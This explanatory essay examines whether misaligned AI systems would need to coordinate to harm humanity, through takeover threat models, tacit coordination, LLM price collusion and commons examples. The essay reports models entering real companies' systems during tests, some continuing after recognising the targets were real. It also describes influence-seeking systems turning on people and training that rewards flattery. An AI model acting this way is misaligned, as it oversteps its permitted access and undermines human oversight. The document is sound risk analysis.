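# Whether misaligned AI systems would need to coordinate to harm humanity

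## The question and the objection behind it

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the classic writing on AI risk concerns a single such system, so far ahead of everything else that it could take control of the world by itself. Several developers now build systems of similar strength, which raises the question of whether misaligned systems would have to work together to do lasting harm to humanity.

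Some people expect that misaligned AI systems would need to coordinate to harm humanity, and find this reassuring. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky voices their view by asking whether many AI systems, each pursuing something different, might "balance each other out."

The strongest form of the argument is that AI systems will have different goals because different firms train them on different data, by different methods and for different customers. If one system tried to seize the world's computers, money or weapons, it would be taking them from the others, which would have a reason to resist and roughly equal means to do so. No single system could then defeat humanity, and any group large enough to try would have to hold together despite its members' conflicting goals. On this view, developers don't have to get every system right,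 as long as the misaligned ones go wrong in different ways.

The hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check is at least as old as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, reproduces an account of the dinner conversations behind the company, in which the founders asked whether a few systems under corporate control or a large number of independent ones would be safer. They chose the large number because competing systems would provide "checks and balances on each other". Sam Altman, one of those founders, said in remarks quoted by the magazine Elektor that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to do the same. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) still argues for something similar, a range of AI types wide enough to hold one another accountable.

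Altman's version contains an assumption that the objection in its strongest form does without. He pictured a well-behaved majority policing a few offenders. The stronger claim is that a balance would hold even if most of the systems, or all of them, were misaligned, simply because they were misaligned differently. That claim is the one at issue here. (The wider case for checks and balances gets its own treatment in "Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people".)

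### Four terms

The objection assumes a *multipolar world*, in which many AI systems have comparable power and none is dominant. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, describes such a world as a fairly stable equilibrium in which AIs both compete and cooperate, and contrasts it with one dominated by a single system.

Late 2026 looks much more like the first than the second, at least among developers. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026), a review of the first week of November, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* then reported a newer Anthropic model in the lead at 65. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier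 Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), so developers must also be running these few models in a very large number of simultaneous sessions. Close test scores are limited evidence, since two models can score the same and still differ in the money, machines and permissions that people give them.

The number of copies could become much larger. Karnofsky's earlier Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates it for the first AI system able to do any job that a human can do remotely from a computer. The essay assumes that training the system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. The training hardware could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. These are rough inputs for a hypothetical system of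 the 2030s, but the estimate shows why the number of firms is a poor guide to the number of systems. A multipolar world might consist of five or six designs and a billion copies, and the argument from differences between firms does not apply to copies of the same design.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several uses of the word *misaligned*. In the one closest to the present topic, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". In Karnofsky's account, a system can have an "aim" without having feelings or desires. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, aimed at checkmate in the sense that it calculated the results of possible moves and chose those that fitted a plan ending in checkmate.

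Developers can produce a misaligned system without intending to. In an example from Karnofsky, a person asks a system in training many questions and rewards the answers she judges correct. The system can earn rewards by answering truthfully or by working out what she believes and telling her that. Both policies give the same answers where she is right, but the second earns more where she is mistaken, so over the long run her rewards push the system towards it. Karnofsky expects the same problem wherever developers train a system by trial and error, rewarding results and giving it wide freedom in how to reach them. He states that he is assuming they take no specific countermeasures.

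An *instrumental goal* is something that a system seeks because it helps with many other goals. Examples are energy, money, computing power and continued operation. A system with almost any task has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task afterwards. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace illustrates how instrumental goals can create conflict, as part of a view she later questions. One agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two agents are probably at odds.

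I would not lean on this too hard – or rather, several of the people who use the idea would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*

A 2026 paper repeats the argument that power and survival help with almost any goal, but it also cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to justify extreme confidence that the resulting risk is large or that it is nil. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), adds that *some* incentive to gain power is far from enough to make a system seek it. The system would also have to weigh its chance of failing, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its position is if it behaves.

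*Indifference* means giving people's welfare no weight. It matters most in what follows because an indifferent AI could harm people without malice or any plan concerning them. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

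The objection relies on AI systems competing with one another, and a shortage of something they all need, such as energy, is one of the best reasons to expect that they would. But people need energy too, so a shortage that made Grace's red agent and cube agent compete with each other would also make both compete with everyone else on the same grid.

### Karnofsky's answer, and a third one

Karnofsky grants that AI systems with different goals might balance each other out, but writes that "counting on it would make me very nervous". The first of his two reasons is that the goals may not differ as much as the objection requires. Developers in different places use similar training methods, which might consistently produce systems that seek, say, digital records of human approval. Many systems would then share the same dangerous aim.

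His other reason is that systems with different aims might still make a deal. They could defeat humanity together, then negotiate or fight over how to divide the world. He suggests that AI systems might find agreements with each other easier to verify and enforce than agreements with people, and that humans would make awkward partners for anyone who wanted to reshape the world radically. The section "How readily AI systems would coordinate" covers how far that is true.

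Both reasons assume that the AI systems are on one side. Karnofsky is explicit about this in the earlier essay, where he writes that a balance of power doesn't seem to help if AIs have different goals from humans and "are willing to coordinate with each other against us", and that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs against those of humans. Adding up the AIs' resources makes sense only if they work toward the same outcome. Even a shared aim doesn't guarantee that. Two systems that each want approval recorded on their *own* servers share an aim in one sense, but they are also rivals.

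Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has given a similar reply. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises one of his concerns as being that many co-equal AIs would cooperate well enough to function as a single one. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, thinks this is probably true but "not super persuasive". That seems a fair description of how it strikes a newcomer, because someone who doubts that rival machines would form an alliance will still doubt it after hearing a prediction that they will.

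A third answer is that people could still lose what they depend on even if the doubter is right that the systems have different goals and never make a deal. The systems might ignore or fight each other, but harm on that scale may not require shared goals or an agreement.

Carlsmith describes a case in which company A's leading model goes rogue, meaning that it starts to seek power in ways nobody authorised. People turn to company B's leading model for help in stopping it, but that model then goes rogue too, without helping company A's model or expecting help from it. Carlsmith calls this uncoordinated power-seeking. The two models may well be enemies, but people can no longer rely on company B's model to restrain company A's.

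In this case, the fact that B opposes A doesn't mean that B protects us. A system may resist a rival's attempt to seize a power station because it wants the station for itself, and the town the station used to supply gains nothing from the resistance. For the objection to work, either rivalry would have to protect people as a by-product, or enough of the systems would have to be on people's side already, which is Altman's well-behaved majority again. "The argument that no bloc is needed" sets out the premises of this reply.

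Formal work has not settled whether misaligned AI systems would need to coordinate to harm humanity. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one AI system facing a unified human authority and leaves the case of several systems to future research. It mentions the strategy of playing AIs against each other, calls such interactions difficult to formalise, and suggests that one AI with an incentive to seize power "could destabilize the whole system". This suggestion is a conjecture about the case of several systems and doesn't follow from the model.

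### Whether coordination is necessary, and whether it is likely

Discussions of this topic often conflate whether AI systems *must* coordinate to cause a catastrophe with whether they *would* coordinate, given the chance. The two questions can have different answers, as a small example shows.

A village and two factories draw water from one spring. The spring yields 100 cubic metres a day, the village needs 40, and each factory uses 60 at full capacity. With one factory running, the village has just enough. With both running, the factories can take everything, and the village goes dry even if their owners have never spoken. The harm therefore doesn't require coordination. Whether coordination is likely depends on the owners and can't be worked out from the spring's flow. If they are sisters who discuss all their business with each other, coordination is very likely, but the harm still doesn't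 require it.

Now suppose the village has its own reservoir, which the factories can drain only by turning two keys at the same moment. The owners would have to coordinate to drain it, so the village need not worry if they are enemies.

People who raise the balance-of-power objection assume that misaligned AI systems would have to work together to harm humanity. One answer is that a single system acting alone could damage at least some of what people depend on.

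The distinction also affects how reassuring it is to find evidence that AI systems don't collude. The total risk is the chance that the systems coordinate times the chance of catastrophe if they do, plus the chance that they don't coordinate times the chance of catastrophe in that case. To use invented numbers, suppose coordination has a 5% chance of happening and would certainly cause a catastrophe, while the chance of catastrophe without it is 10%. Coordination then contributes 5 percentage points to the total risk, and the scenario without it contributes 9.5. Ruling out coordination entirely would lower the total from 14.5% to 10%. The strong form of the objection in effect assumes that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is zero, which evidence about collusion can't establish.

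None of this makes the uncoordinated route probable. Carlsmith points out that anyone who predicts either route must explain why all the relevant systems are misaligned and not just one. Anyone who predicts a coordinated takeover must also explain why the systems are able to coordinate, why it is in their interest when sharing the winnings leaves less for each, and why they would deal with one another and not with some group of humans. The uncoordinated route doesn't require those explanations, but if people lose control only when several systems go rogue independently, anyone who predicts it must explain why they all do so within the same period. A long gap would give people time to catch and correct the first failure before the next begins. Similarly, the village always has enough to drink if one factory runs only in spring and the other only in autumn.

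## What counts as coordination

Two AI systems can do the same harmful thing at the same moment without either taking the other into account. In the earlier example, two factories can drain the village reservoir only by turning two keys at once. There are at least four ways both keys might be turned.

The owners might meet and agree to turn them at noon on Friday. This is *explicit agreement*, which requires a channel for making and accepting proposals.

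Or the owners might never speak. Each knows that the other wants the water, and that both factories restart their pumps at noon on the first of the month. Each guesses that the other will pick that moment, and turns the key then. This is *tacit coordination*, which the economist Thomas Schelling classically described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He also asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 out of 42 named heads. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*. It doesn't have to be the best answer, as long as each person expects it to stand out to the other.

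Now suppose the owners hate each other, but both bought their key-turning machines from the same manufacturer, and a fault in the machines' clocks turns both keys at three in the morning. This is *correlated conduct*, which comes from a common cause. *Parallel conduct* comes from a common incentive. For example, if the machines came from different manufacturers and each turned its key whenever its own factory's tank ran low, a hot week could drain both tanks and so turn both keys in the same hour.

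The village loses its water in every case, but the factory owners are coordinating only if each would have left their key alone had they expected the other to do so. Owners who are coordinating would do this whether or not they had talked, because one key opens nothing. In the faulty clock and low tank cases, each factory's key would be turned regardless. Similarly, an AI system is coordinating with others towards a joint result if it would act differently when it expected them to act differently. Systems that pass this test form a bloc, whether they reached their understanding in words or by guessing. Correlated and parallel conduct don't make a bloc, even if they look like a conspiracy from outside. Hatred between the owners would therefore help prevent a plot, but it wouldn't protect the village from a faulty clock.

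Distinguishing the remaining cases requires other experiments. Cutting the telephone line between the owners would prevent an explicit agreement but not a tacit one. Giving one factory a different clock would end the correlated conduct, and filling one factory's tank would end the parallel conduct.

The test fails without the words "towards a joint result". In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and together they can make the bank collapse. But each of them would much prefer the others to leave their money in, whereas someone who is coordinating wants the others to do their part. Similarly, an AI system that seizes a power station because it expects a rival to seize it first is responding to the rival but not working with it.

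### Pricing algorithms that never talk

The best-studied example of machines coordinating without communication comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple learning programs set the prices. Each program used a method called Q-learning. It kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from charging each of 15 possible prices, given the prices all the firms had charged in the previous period, and corrected the table by trial and error. Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could not send messages to each other.

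The study measured the result as a profit gain, Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N), where π is the programs' average profit, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms had priced as a single monopolist. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With two firms, the programs typically reached a gain between 0.7 and 0.9. In the baseline market, the gain was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

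High prices alone wouldn't prove coordination, because two programs might make similar mistakes, each trying too few low prices to find out that they were profitable. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. The other program cut its price too, and over the next several periods both prices climbed back to roughly where they had been. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. The experiment comes very close to running the test directly, since the researchers changed one party's conduct and the other responded in a way that sustained the joint result.

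The table contains different prices to charge after a rival has just cooperated and after it has just undercut, because learning favoured that difference. I think that's enough to count as coordination for the present purpose, even if a table of numbers can't expect anything, because customers pay the same whether or not it does.

Language models reach high prices much faster than Q-learning, which needed hundreds of thousands of periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices after reading the market's history and their own notes from earlier rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that lower prices sell more units, though their prices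 were still above that level. In their written plans, the agents also expressed concern about starting a price war, which is an expectation about how the rival would respond.

Two agents built on the same model might also set similar prices because they share weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. To distinguish this from coordination, an experimenter can show one agent a false history in which its rival has just cut prices. If the agent changes its own price in response, shared weights aren't the whole explanation. Either way, the agents exchange no messages that a regulator could inspect.

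### Many systems failing at once

A harder case comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), a two-part essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Part I describes a slow loss of human control and belongs under "Harm from competition itself". In Part II, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. These systems score well in training because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence, and they make themselves useful after release for the same reason. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often this would happen.

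Meanwhile, people come to depend on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many of them failed together. An influence-seeking system may then gain more by preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe than by continuing to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes the first systems to fail. Their failures worsen the disruption, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike any in their training and makes them fail too, while frightened people add to the damage.

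The essay combines two processes, and only the first is clearly catastrophe without coordination. In that process, systems break down in unfamiliar conditions. Their failures are correlated, or one causes the next, as when one overloaded power line brings down another, but no system is choosing what to do based on what others will do. The influence-seeking systems are harder to classify. Whether such a system benefits from misbehaving depends on whether society recovers, which depends partly on how many other systems misbehave.

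Suppose that 100 automated systems run a country's essential services, and that people can restore order unless at least 40 of the systems are disabled or turn on them. An influence-seeking system does best to turn on people if order is going to collapse, and to behave if it isn't, because people would then be able to shut it down. If a cyberattack disables 50 systems, order is already lost, and each influence-seeker can act whatever the others do, which is parallel conduct. If the attack disables only 10, an influence-seeker has no reason to turn on people unless it expects at least 29 others to do the same. Unlike the depositor in a bank run, it also wants the others to act. This is tacit coordination, and the cyberattack serves as the focal point, much as noon did for Schelling's strangers.

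How much coordination is needed therefore depends on how fragile the services are. If 12 failures were enough to prevent recovery, an attack that disabled 10 systems would leave an influence-seeker needing one partner. If 10 were enough, it would need none. Christiano also imagines a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order, their automated forces ignore it, and the measures the leaders take in response fail in the same way. The question of how much coordination is needed arises there too, because the obedient units could switch off a single disobedient one.

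### One test environment and four developers

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and Meta about a week later. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The sequence of announcements suggests that models from rival firms had independently started doing the same thing. None of the accounts describes contact between different firms' models.

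What the tests had in common was a supplier, a company called Irregular that evaluates how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported the connection in August. Irregular itself described Meta's case as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, then reported Irregular's confirmation that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all belonged to a single issue. (The attack by OpenAI's agents on the Hugging Face platform was a different incident, which comes up in "How readily AI systems would coordinate".)

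The fullest public explanation is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the tests, a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and its instructions set no limits on where it could look. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations.

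A Claude model searching for its hidden target would have done the same even if it had expected Gemini to stay inside its own test. The two had no joint result to work towards. Closing the connection would have kept the models off the internet whatever they tried. So this was mainly correlated conduct. It was also partly parallel conduct, because every model with such a task has a reason to try whatever machines it can reach.

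Constantin concludes that the affair was about managing a supplier, not about four laboratories losing control of four models. That seems to explain how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Anthropic reports that three of its models saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, while Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, but its three models did respond differently to the same false instruction.

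Anthropic also saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. This is a developer's judgement of its own products, and Anthropic was still arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluator, when it published. If the judgement is correct, the breaches aren't an example of misaligned systems acting in parallel. They still count against one step in the balance-of-power objection, the assumption that differences between firms will keep their failures separate, because four firms with different models shared a supplier and were all affected by the same mistake.

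### Whether a thousand copies are one agent

Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same model, Opus 4.7, attempting the same exercise. In all four it eventually recognised that the target was real but didn't stop, and in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. This could be described as four agents behaving badly or as one agent doing so four times.

Whether a thousand copies of a model count as one system or a thousand depends on the purpose of the count. For estimating the chance of failure, they are much closer to one system, because every copy shares any flaw in the weights. For the same reason, having a second copy check the first copy's work is a weak precaution, at least where the flaw also affects checking.

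Copies can still be rivals if each wants approval recorded on *its own* servers. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. By the test from the reservoir example, a thousand copies form a bloc if each waits for a certain date because it expects the other 999 to act then, but not if they all just misread the same tax rule. The test is hard to apply to copies, since a copy can't easily suppose that the others will decide differently when they all run the same reasoning. "How readily AI systems would coordinate" discusses this problem in decision theory.

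In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger raised a similar question about whole populations of AI systems. A population is *homogeneous* if its systems were trained in much the same way and *heterogeneous* if they were trained very differently.

Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be similar to one another, especially in whether they are aligned with people. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of someone else's. The few that train their own will imitate what has already worked, because failed training runs are expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to help build the next ones, which may then inherit their faults. If he is right, Altman's mix of a well-behaved majority and a few offenders is unlikely, because the systems would tend to be either all aligned or all misaligned.

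People who replied to Hubinger asked exactly what would be alike. One expected developers to share learning algorithms but fine-tune their systems (train them further) on different data for different jobs, and thought alignment could depend heavily on that further training. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly directs it to a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

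Another participant thought that training failures would produce more or less random goals, so two misaligned systems would rarely share a goal. Hubinger disagreed for much the same reason as Karnofsky, arguing that similar training should favour the same simple substitutes for the intended goal. These substitutes might look random to people but still recur across training runs.

Nobody in that exchange had experiments that could settle the question, and Anthropic's three models are too small a sample to help much. But even on Hubinger's view, similar systems wouldn't necessarily be allies. One participant, arguing for homogeneity, pointed out that the fighter aircraft of the Second World War were much alike because each country had converged on what worked. Yet opposing sides flew these similar aircraft against each other, as Britain did with the Spitfire and Germany with the Messerschmitt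 109.

### Misaligned with people and misaligned with each other

The objection treats disagreement among AI systems as good for people. Measuring that disagreement separately from disagreement between AI systems and people helps show what the objection assumes. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines the misalignment of a population, which may contain people, AI systems or both, as the probability that two randomly chosen members hold incompatible goals in a given area of life.

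When every goal excludes every other, the score is the fraction of pairs of agents whose goals differ. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If they split five and five between two goals, 25 of those pairs differ, and the score is about 0.56. If they split nine and one, it is 0.2, and if all ten share a goal, it is 0. With k goals, the score is highest when agents are spread evenly among them, and in a large population this maximum approaches (k − 1)/k. When goals conflict only partly, each pair is weighted by the probability that the two goals are incompatible. The measure can also account for how much each agent cares about its goals.

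One of the paper's examples has three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, where all three want roughly compatible things, misalignment is 0.09. For household goods, where the system tempts the customer into late-night purchases she regrets, it is 0.42, and the average of the two areas is 0.26. The inputs are illustrative assumptions. For household goods, Kierans and colleagues set conflict at 0.3 between retailer and recommender, 0.5 between customer and retailer, and 0.9 between customer and recommender. The two commercial parties are therefore somewhat at odds with each other but more at odds with the customer, which the single figure of 0.42 does not show.

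The same thing happens with AI systems and people. As an example, we can apply the formula to four possible arrangements of ten people who share a goal and ten AI systems.

| Goals of the ten AI systems | Conflict between two AIs | Conflict between an AI and a person | Score for all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same goal as the people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared goal, incompatible with the people's | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
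| Ten goals, incompatible with each other and with the people's | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Ten goals, incompatible with each other but compatible with the people's | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

Ten chess programs in the same tournament would fit the last row. Their goals are incompatible with one another, but they pose no danger to people.

Someone who relies on the balance of power would rather face ten misaligned systems with ten different goals than ten that share one. Moving from shared to different goals raises the measured conflict among the AIs from 0 to 1, but every AI's goal is still incompatible with the people's. The measure doesn't show whether the AIs' rivalry would protect anyone. In its basic form, it gives every agent equal weight, so a system that controls a power grid counts the same as one that sorts photographs. It also doesn't predict whether anyone will fight over incompatible goals.

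## The argument that no bloc is needed

The argument that misaligned AI systems could cause a catastrophe without forming a bloc has five premises:

1. Many capable AI systems have goals that give people no weight.
2. In pursuing those goals, the systems take what people need, or come into conflict with people who would stop them.
3. The harms from separate systems add up to a catastrophe, or one system's act is enough to cause one.
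4. Rivalry among the systems doesn't prevent the harm.
5. People can't enforce limits on the systems.

If all five are true, people suffer a catastrophe that no AI systems agreed to cause. Carlsmith comes close to this argument when he imagines people relying on powerful AI systems to check one another. He thinks the situation would look "quite dire" whether the systems teamed up against people or each decided to "go their own way" and stopped taking instructions. His earlier argument, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out step by step, includes the claim that some AI power-seeking will scale "(in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers humanity. Power-seeking on that scale could come from a bloc or from many systems that ignore each other.

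If the five premises could all be true at once, then catastrophe doesn't require coordination. It is much harder to show that an uncoordinated catastrophe is *likely*, because each premise has to be probable given the ones before it. If each had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be only about 17%.

"Harm through indifference and the pursuit of resources" covers how AI systems might take what people need. "Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people" covers whether rivals or governments could stop them. The remaining claims are that many systems would be indifferent to people, and that separate acts could together cause a catastrophe or a single act could be enough.

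### Whether many systems would be indifferent

In her 2022 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace listed objections to the standard case for existential risk (x-risk) from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. The standard case concerns systems that would do best by taking control of everything, which goes well beyond indifference. Her objections still matter here because an indifferent system might pursue its goals too weakly or modestly to hurt anyone.

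Grace argues that a system can push towards a result without doing everything that would bring it about. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents. A household robot, for example, might run on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy the house reliably but would never look for strange new ways to do so. Grace thinks many buyers would prefer a system like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. An AI system working for Walmart might plan and forecast without considering whether to build nanotechnology that manipulates shoppers' brains.

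Jenner and Treutlein reply that the danger depends on how hard the task is. A system can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But a system that reliably does something no human can do must have found a new way to do it, and most new ways of doing very hard things involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make tasks harder. An AI system that places political advertisements might win an election harmlessly, but once the other party has a similar system, each has to beat a much stronger opponent.

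That example is a problem for anyone who finds a multipolar world reassuring, because competition between the systems' *users* creates demand for systems that pursue goals with determination, which Grace hopes buyers will avoid. She answers that buyers won't pay for systems whose side effects hurt them. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly deploy a system that produces bad results, but think people might not notice the problem until it is too late to fix.

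Grace also objects that few goals are best served by seizing everything. She would like some good romance, for example, and control of the universe would probably help, but gaining it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. She adds that large-scale accumulation only helps with goals about the fairly distant future. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their chess. She also imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In this scenario, people buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone is never the systems' best strategy.

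Jenner and Treutlein answer that goals spanning a few years are long enough to be dangerous if an AI system could take over the world within one year, and they think it would need less time than that. Their answer is least convincing in a multipolar world, where a system attempting a takeover would face rivals of similar strength as well as people. Carlsmith, whose position is in between, expects developers to build systems that plan and care about results in the world. He finds it harder to judge how far ahead those systems would look, since many useful tasks are short, though a client might want help growing a company over five years. He considers it "much less clear" whether such systems would find it *worthwhile* to go rogue. He says the traditional argument assumes that one system could take over very easily, so even a slight benefit would justify doing so.

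The argument that no bloc is needed assumes less ambitious systems than the argument Grace criticises, because a system doesn't have to attempt a takeover to use more electricity or water than people can spare. Her Amazon systems could do that by outbidding everyone else for electricity. But a system with modest goals has less reason to resist when a government tells it to stop. The more modest the systems' goals are, the more the argument depends on people being unable to enforce limits.

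Grace also doubts that training errors would leave AI systems with values very far from ours. AI systems have learned human faces so well that the faces they generate almost never lack a nose, and she suspects that they could learn human values about as accurately. Jenner and Treutlein distinguish small errors everywhere from large errors in a few situations. If a system's goal is slightly off in every situation, its conduct will be nearly as good as its developers intended. But suppose trainers reward a system whenever its sensors show that all is well. It may behave properly in every ordinary situation and still prefer tampering with the sensors to fixing a problem, because it would give weight only to what people see, not to what happens to them.

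Grace's last objection is that the standard argument would also imply that corporations will destroy humanity. She rewrites it with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that aren't the same as human welfare, and they can do things far beyond any individual. Yet people have kept the problems corporations cause more or less under control. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It consists of a relatively small number of people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate.

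This explains why no single corporation has taken over, but not why many corporations acting separately haven't ruined everyone. They have done some damage that way, for example by overfishing the seas. One difference from AI systems is that corporations depend on people as customers and staff, and courts can fine them or break them up. But AI systems might remain dependent on people in similar ways, at least while people own the machines they run on.

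Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The premise that many systems would be indifferent to people is likewise reasonable but not overwhelmingly likely. It is most plausible for systems given hard, competitive tasks that last several years, and nobody has shown that these systems would give people no weight at all.

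### How separate harms add up

Some harms need a joint effort. As Grace points out, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, so a system somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be expected to invent better weapons by itself. A million AI systems could perhaps do it together, but they would have to share their work, and rivals might refuse. Other harms add up without any cooperation, such as the drain on an aquifer when many systems pump water from it.

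Suppose the aquifer contains 100 units of water and several AI systems pump from it. A village depends on a shallow well, which runs dry if fewer than 30 units are left. Each unit costs more to raise as the water level falls, so let the profit on each unit equal the number of units left. If the systems take Q units in total, one that takes q of them earns q(100 − Q).

A profit-maximizing bloc will choose the Q that makes Q(100 − Q) largest, which is 50. That leaves 50 units, so the village has water. The bloc leaves this water only because pumping more would raise the cost of all the water it takes.

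Systems that act separately take more. If the others take R units between them, a system that takes q units earns q(100 − R − q), which is largest when q = (100 − R)/2, or half of what the others leave. If n systems all do this and take equal amounts, then R = (n − 1)q, so q = 100/(n + 1). The other half of what the others leave stays in the ground, so the amount left is also 100/(n + 1).

| Who is pumping | Units left | Total profit | Village well |
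|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc of any size | 50 | 2,500 | Has water |
| Two rivals | 33.3 | 2,222 | Has water |
| Three rivals | 25 | 1,875 | Dry |
| Four rivals | 20 | 1,600 | Dry |
| Nine rivals | 10 | 900 | Dry |

Suppose four systems start as a bloc, each taking 12.5 units and earning 625. One breaks the agreement and takes 31.25 units, which raises its profit to about 977. The village still has water, but only just, with 31.25 units left. A second system responds by raising its share to 21.875 units, and the well runs dry. Once no system can gain by changing its share, each takes 20 units and earns only 400.

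All four would have earned more by sticking to the agreement. But when one system pumps an extra unit, it raises costs for everyone and bears only part of the increase. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, argues that making individual AI systems reliable isn't enough to avoid every risk from AI, because agents pursuing their own interests can produce results that none of them wants.

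In this example, coordination among indifferent systems saves the village. This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the systems profit from leaving some water in the ground. If they want the water as a raw material and don't mind what it costs to pump, a bloc will take all of it too. For cases in between, suppose each unit is worth an extra v to the systems, however much is left. A bloc then leaves (100 − v)/2 units, which is exactly the 30 units the village needs when v is 40, and nothing when v is 100. Four rivals leave nothing once v reaches 25.

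Rivals might also damage one another's ability to take resources. If the four systems wreck each other's pumps until each can raise only 10 units, they leave 60, more than the bloc would. This is the best case for the balance-of-power objection, but it requires a fight that damages the pumps without damaging the village or its well.

The example also ignores time. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, in *Harvesting the Commons*, observe that most economic theory about shared resources does the same. They trace it to a 1979 model in which herdsmen decide just once how to use a common pasture. Real aquifers and pastures can recover, and a system that expects to need water next year has a reason to leave some. More takers also need not exhaust a resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models populations that draw on a common resource and finds conditions under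 which it survives even when the number of greedy ones becomes large.

The example shows only that separate systems can take more than a bloc would, and so cause a shortage that the bloc would have avoided. Biologists have found something similar in models of infection, as "The comparison with competing pathogens" describes. The example doesn't show that a bloc would generally be safer for people than rival systems, because the villagers in it can't vote, sue or cut the power to the pumps. If they could, a bloc would be better placed than a lone system to defeat them, and it might decide to fill in their well.

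### When one act is enough

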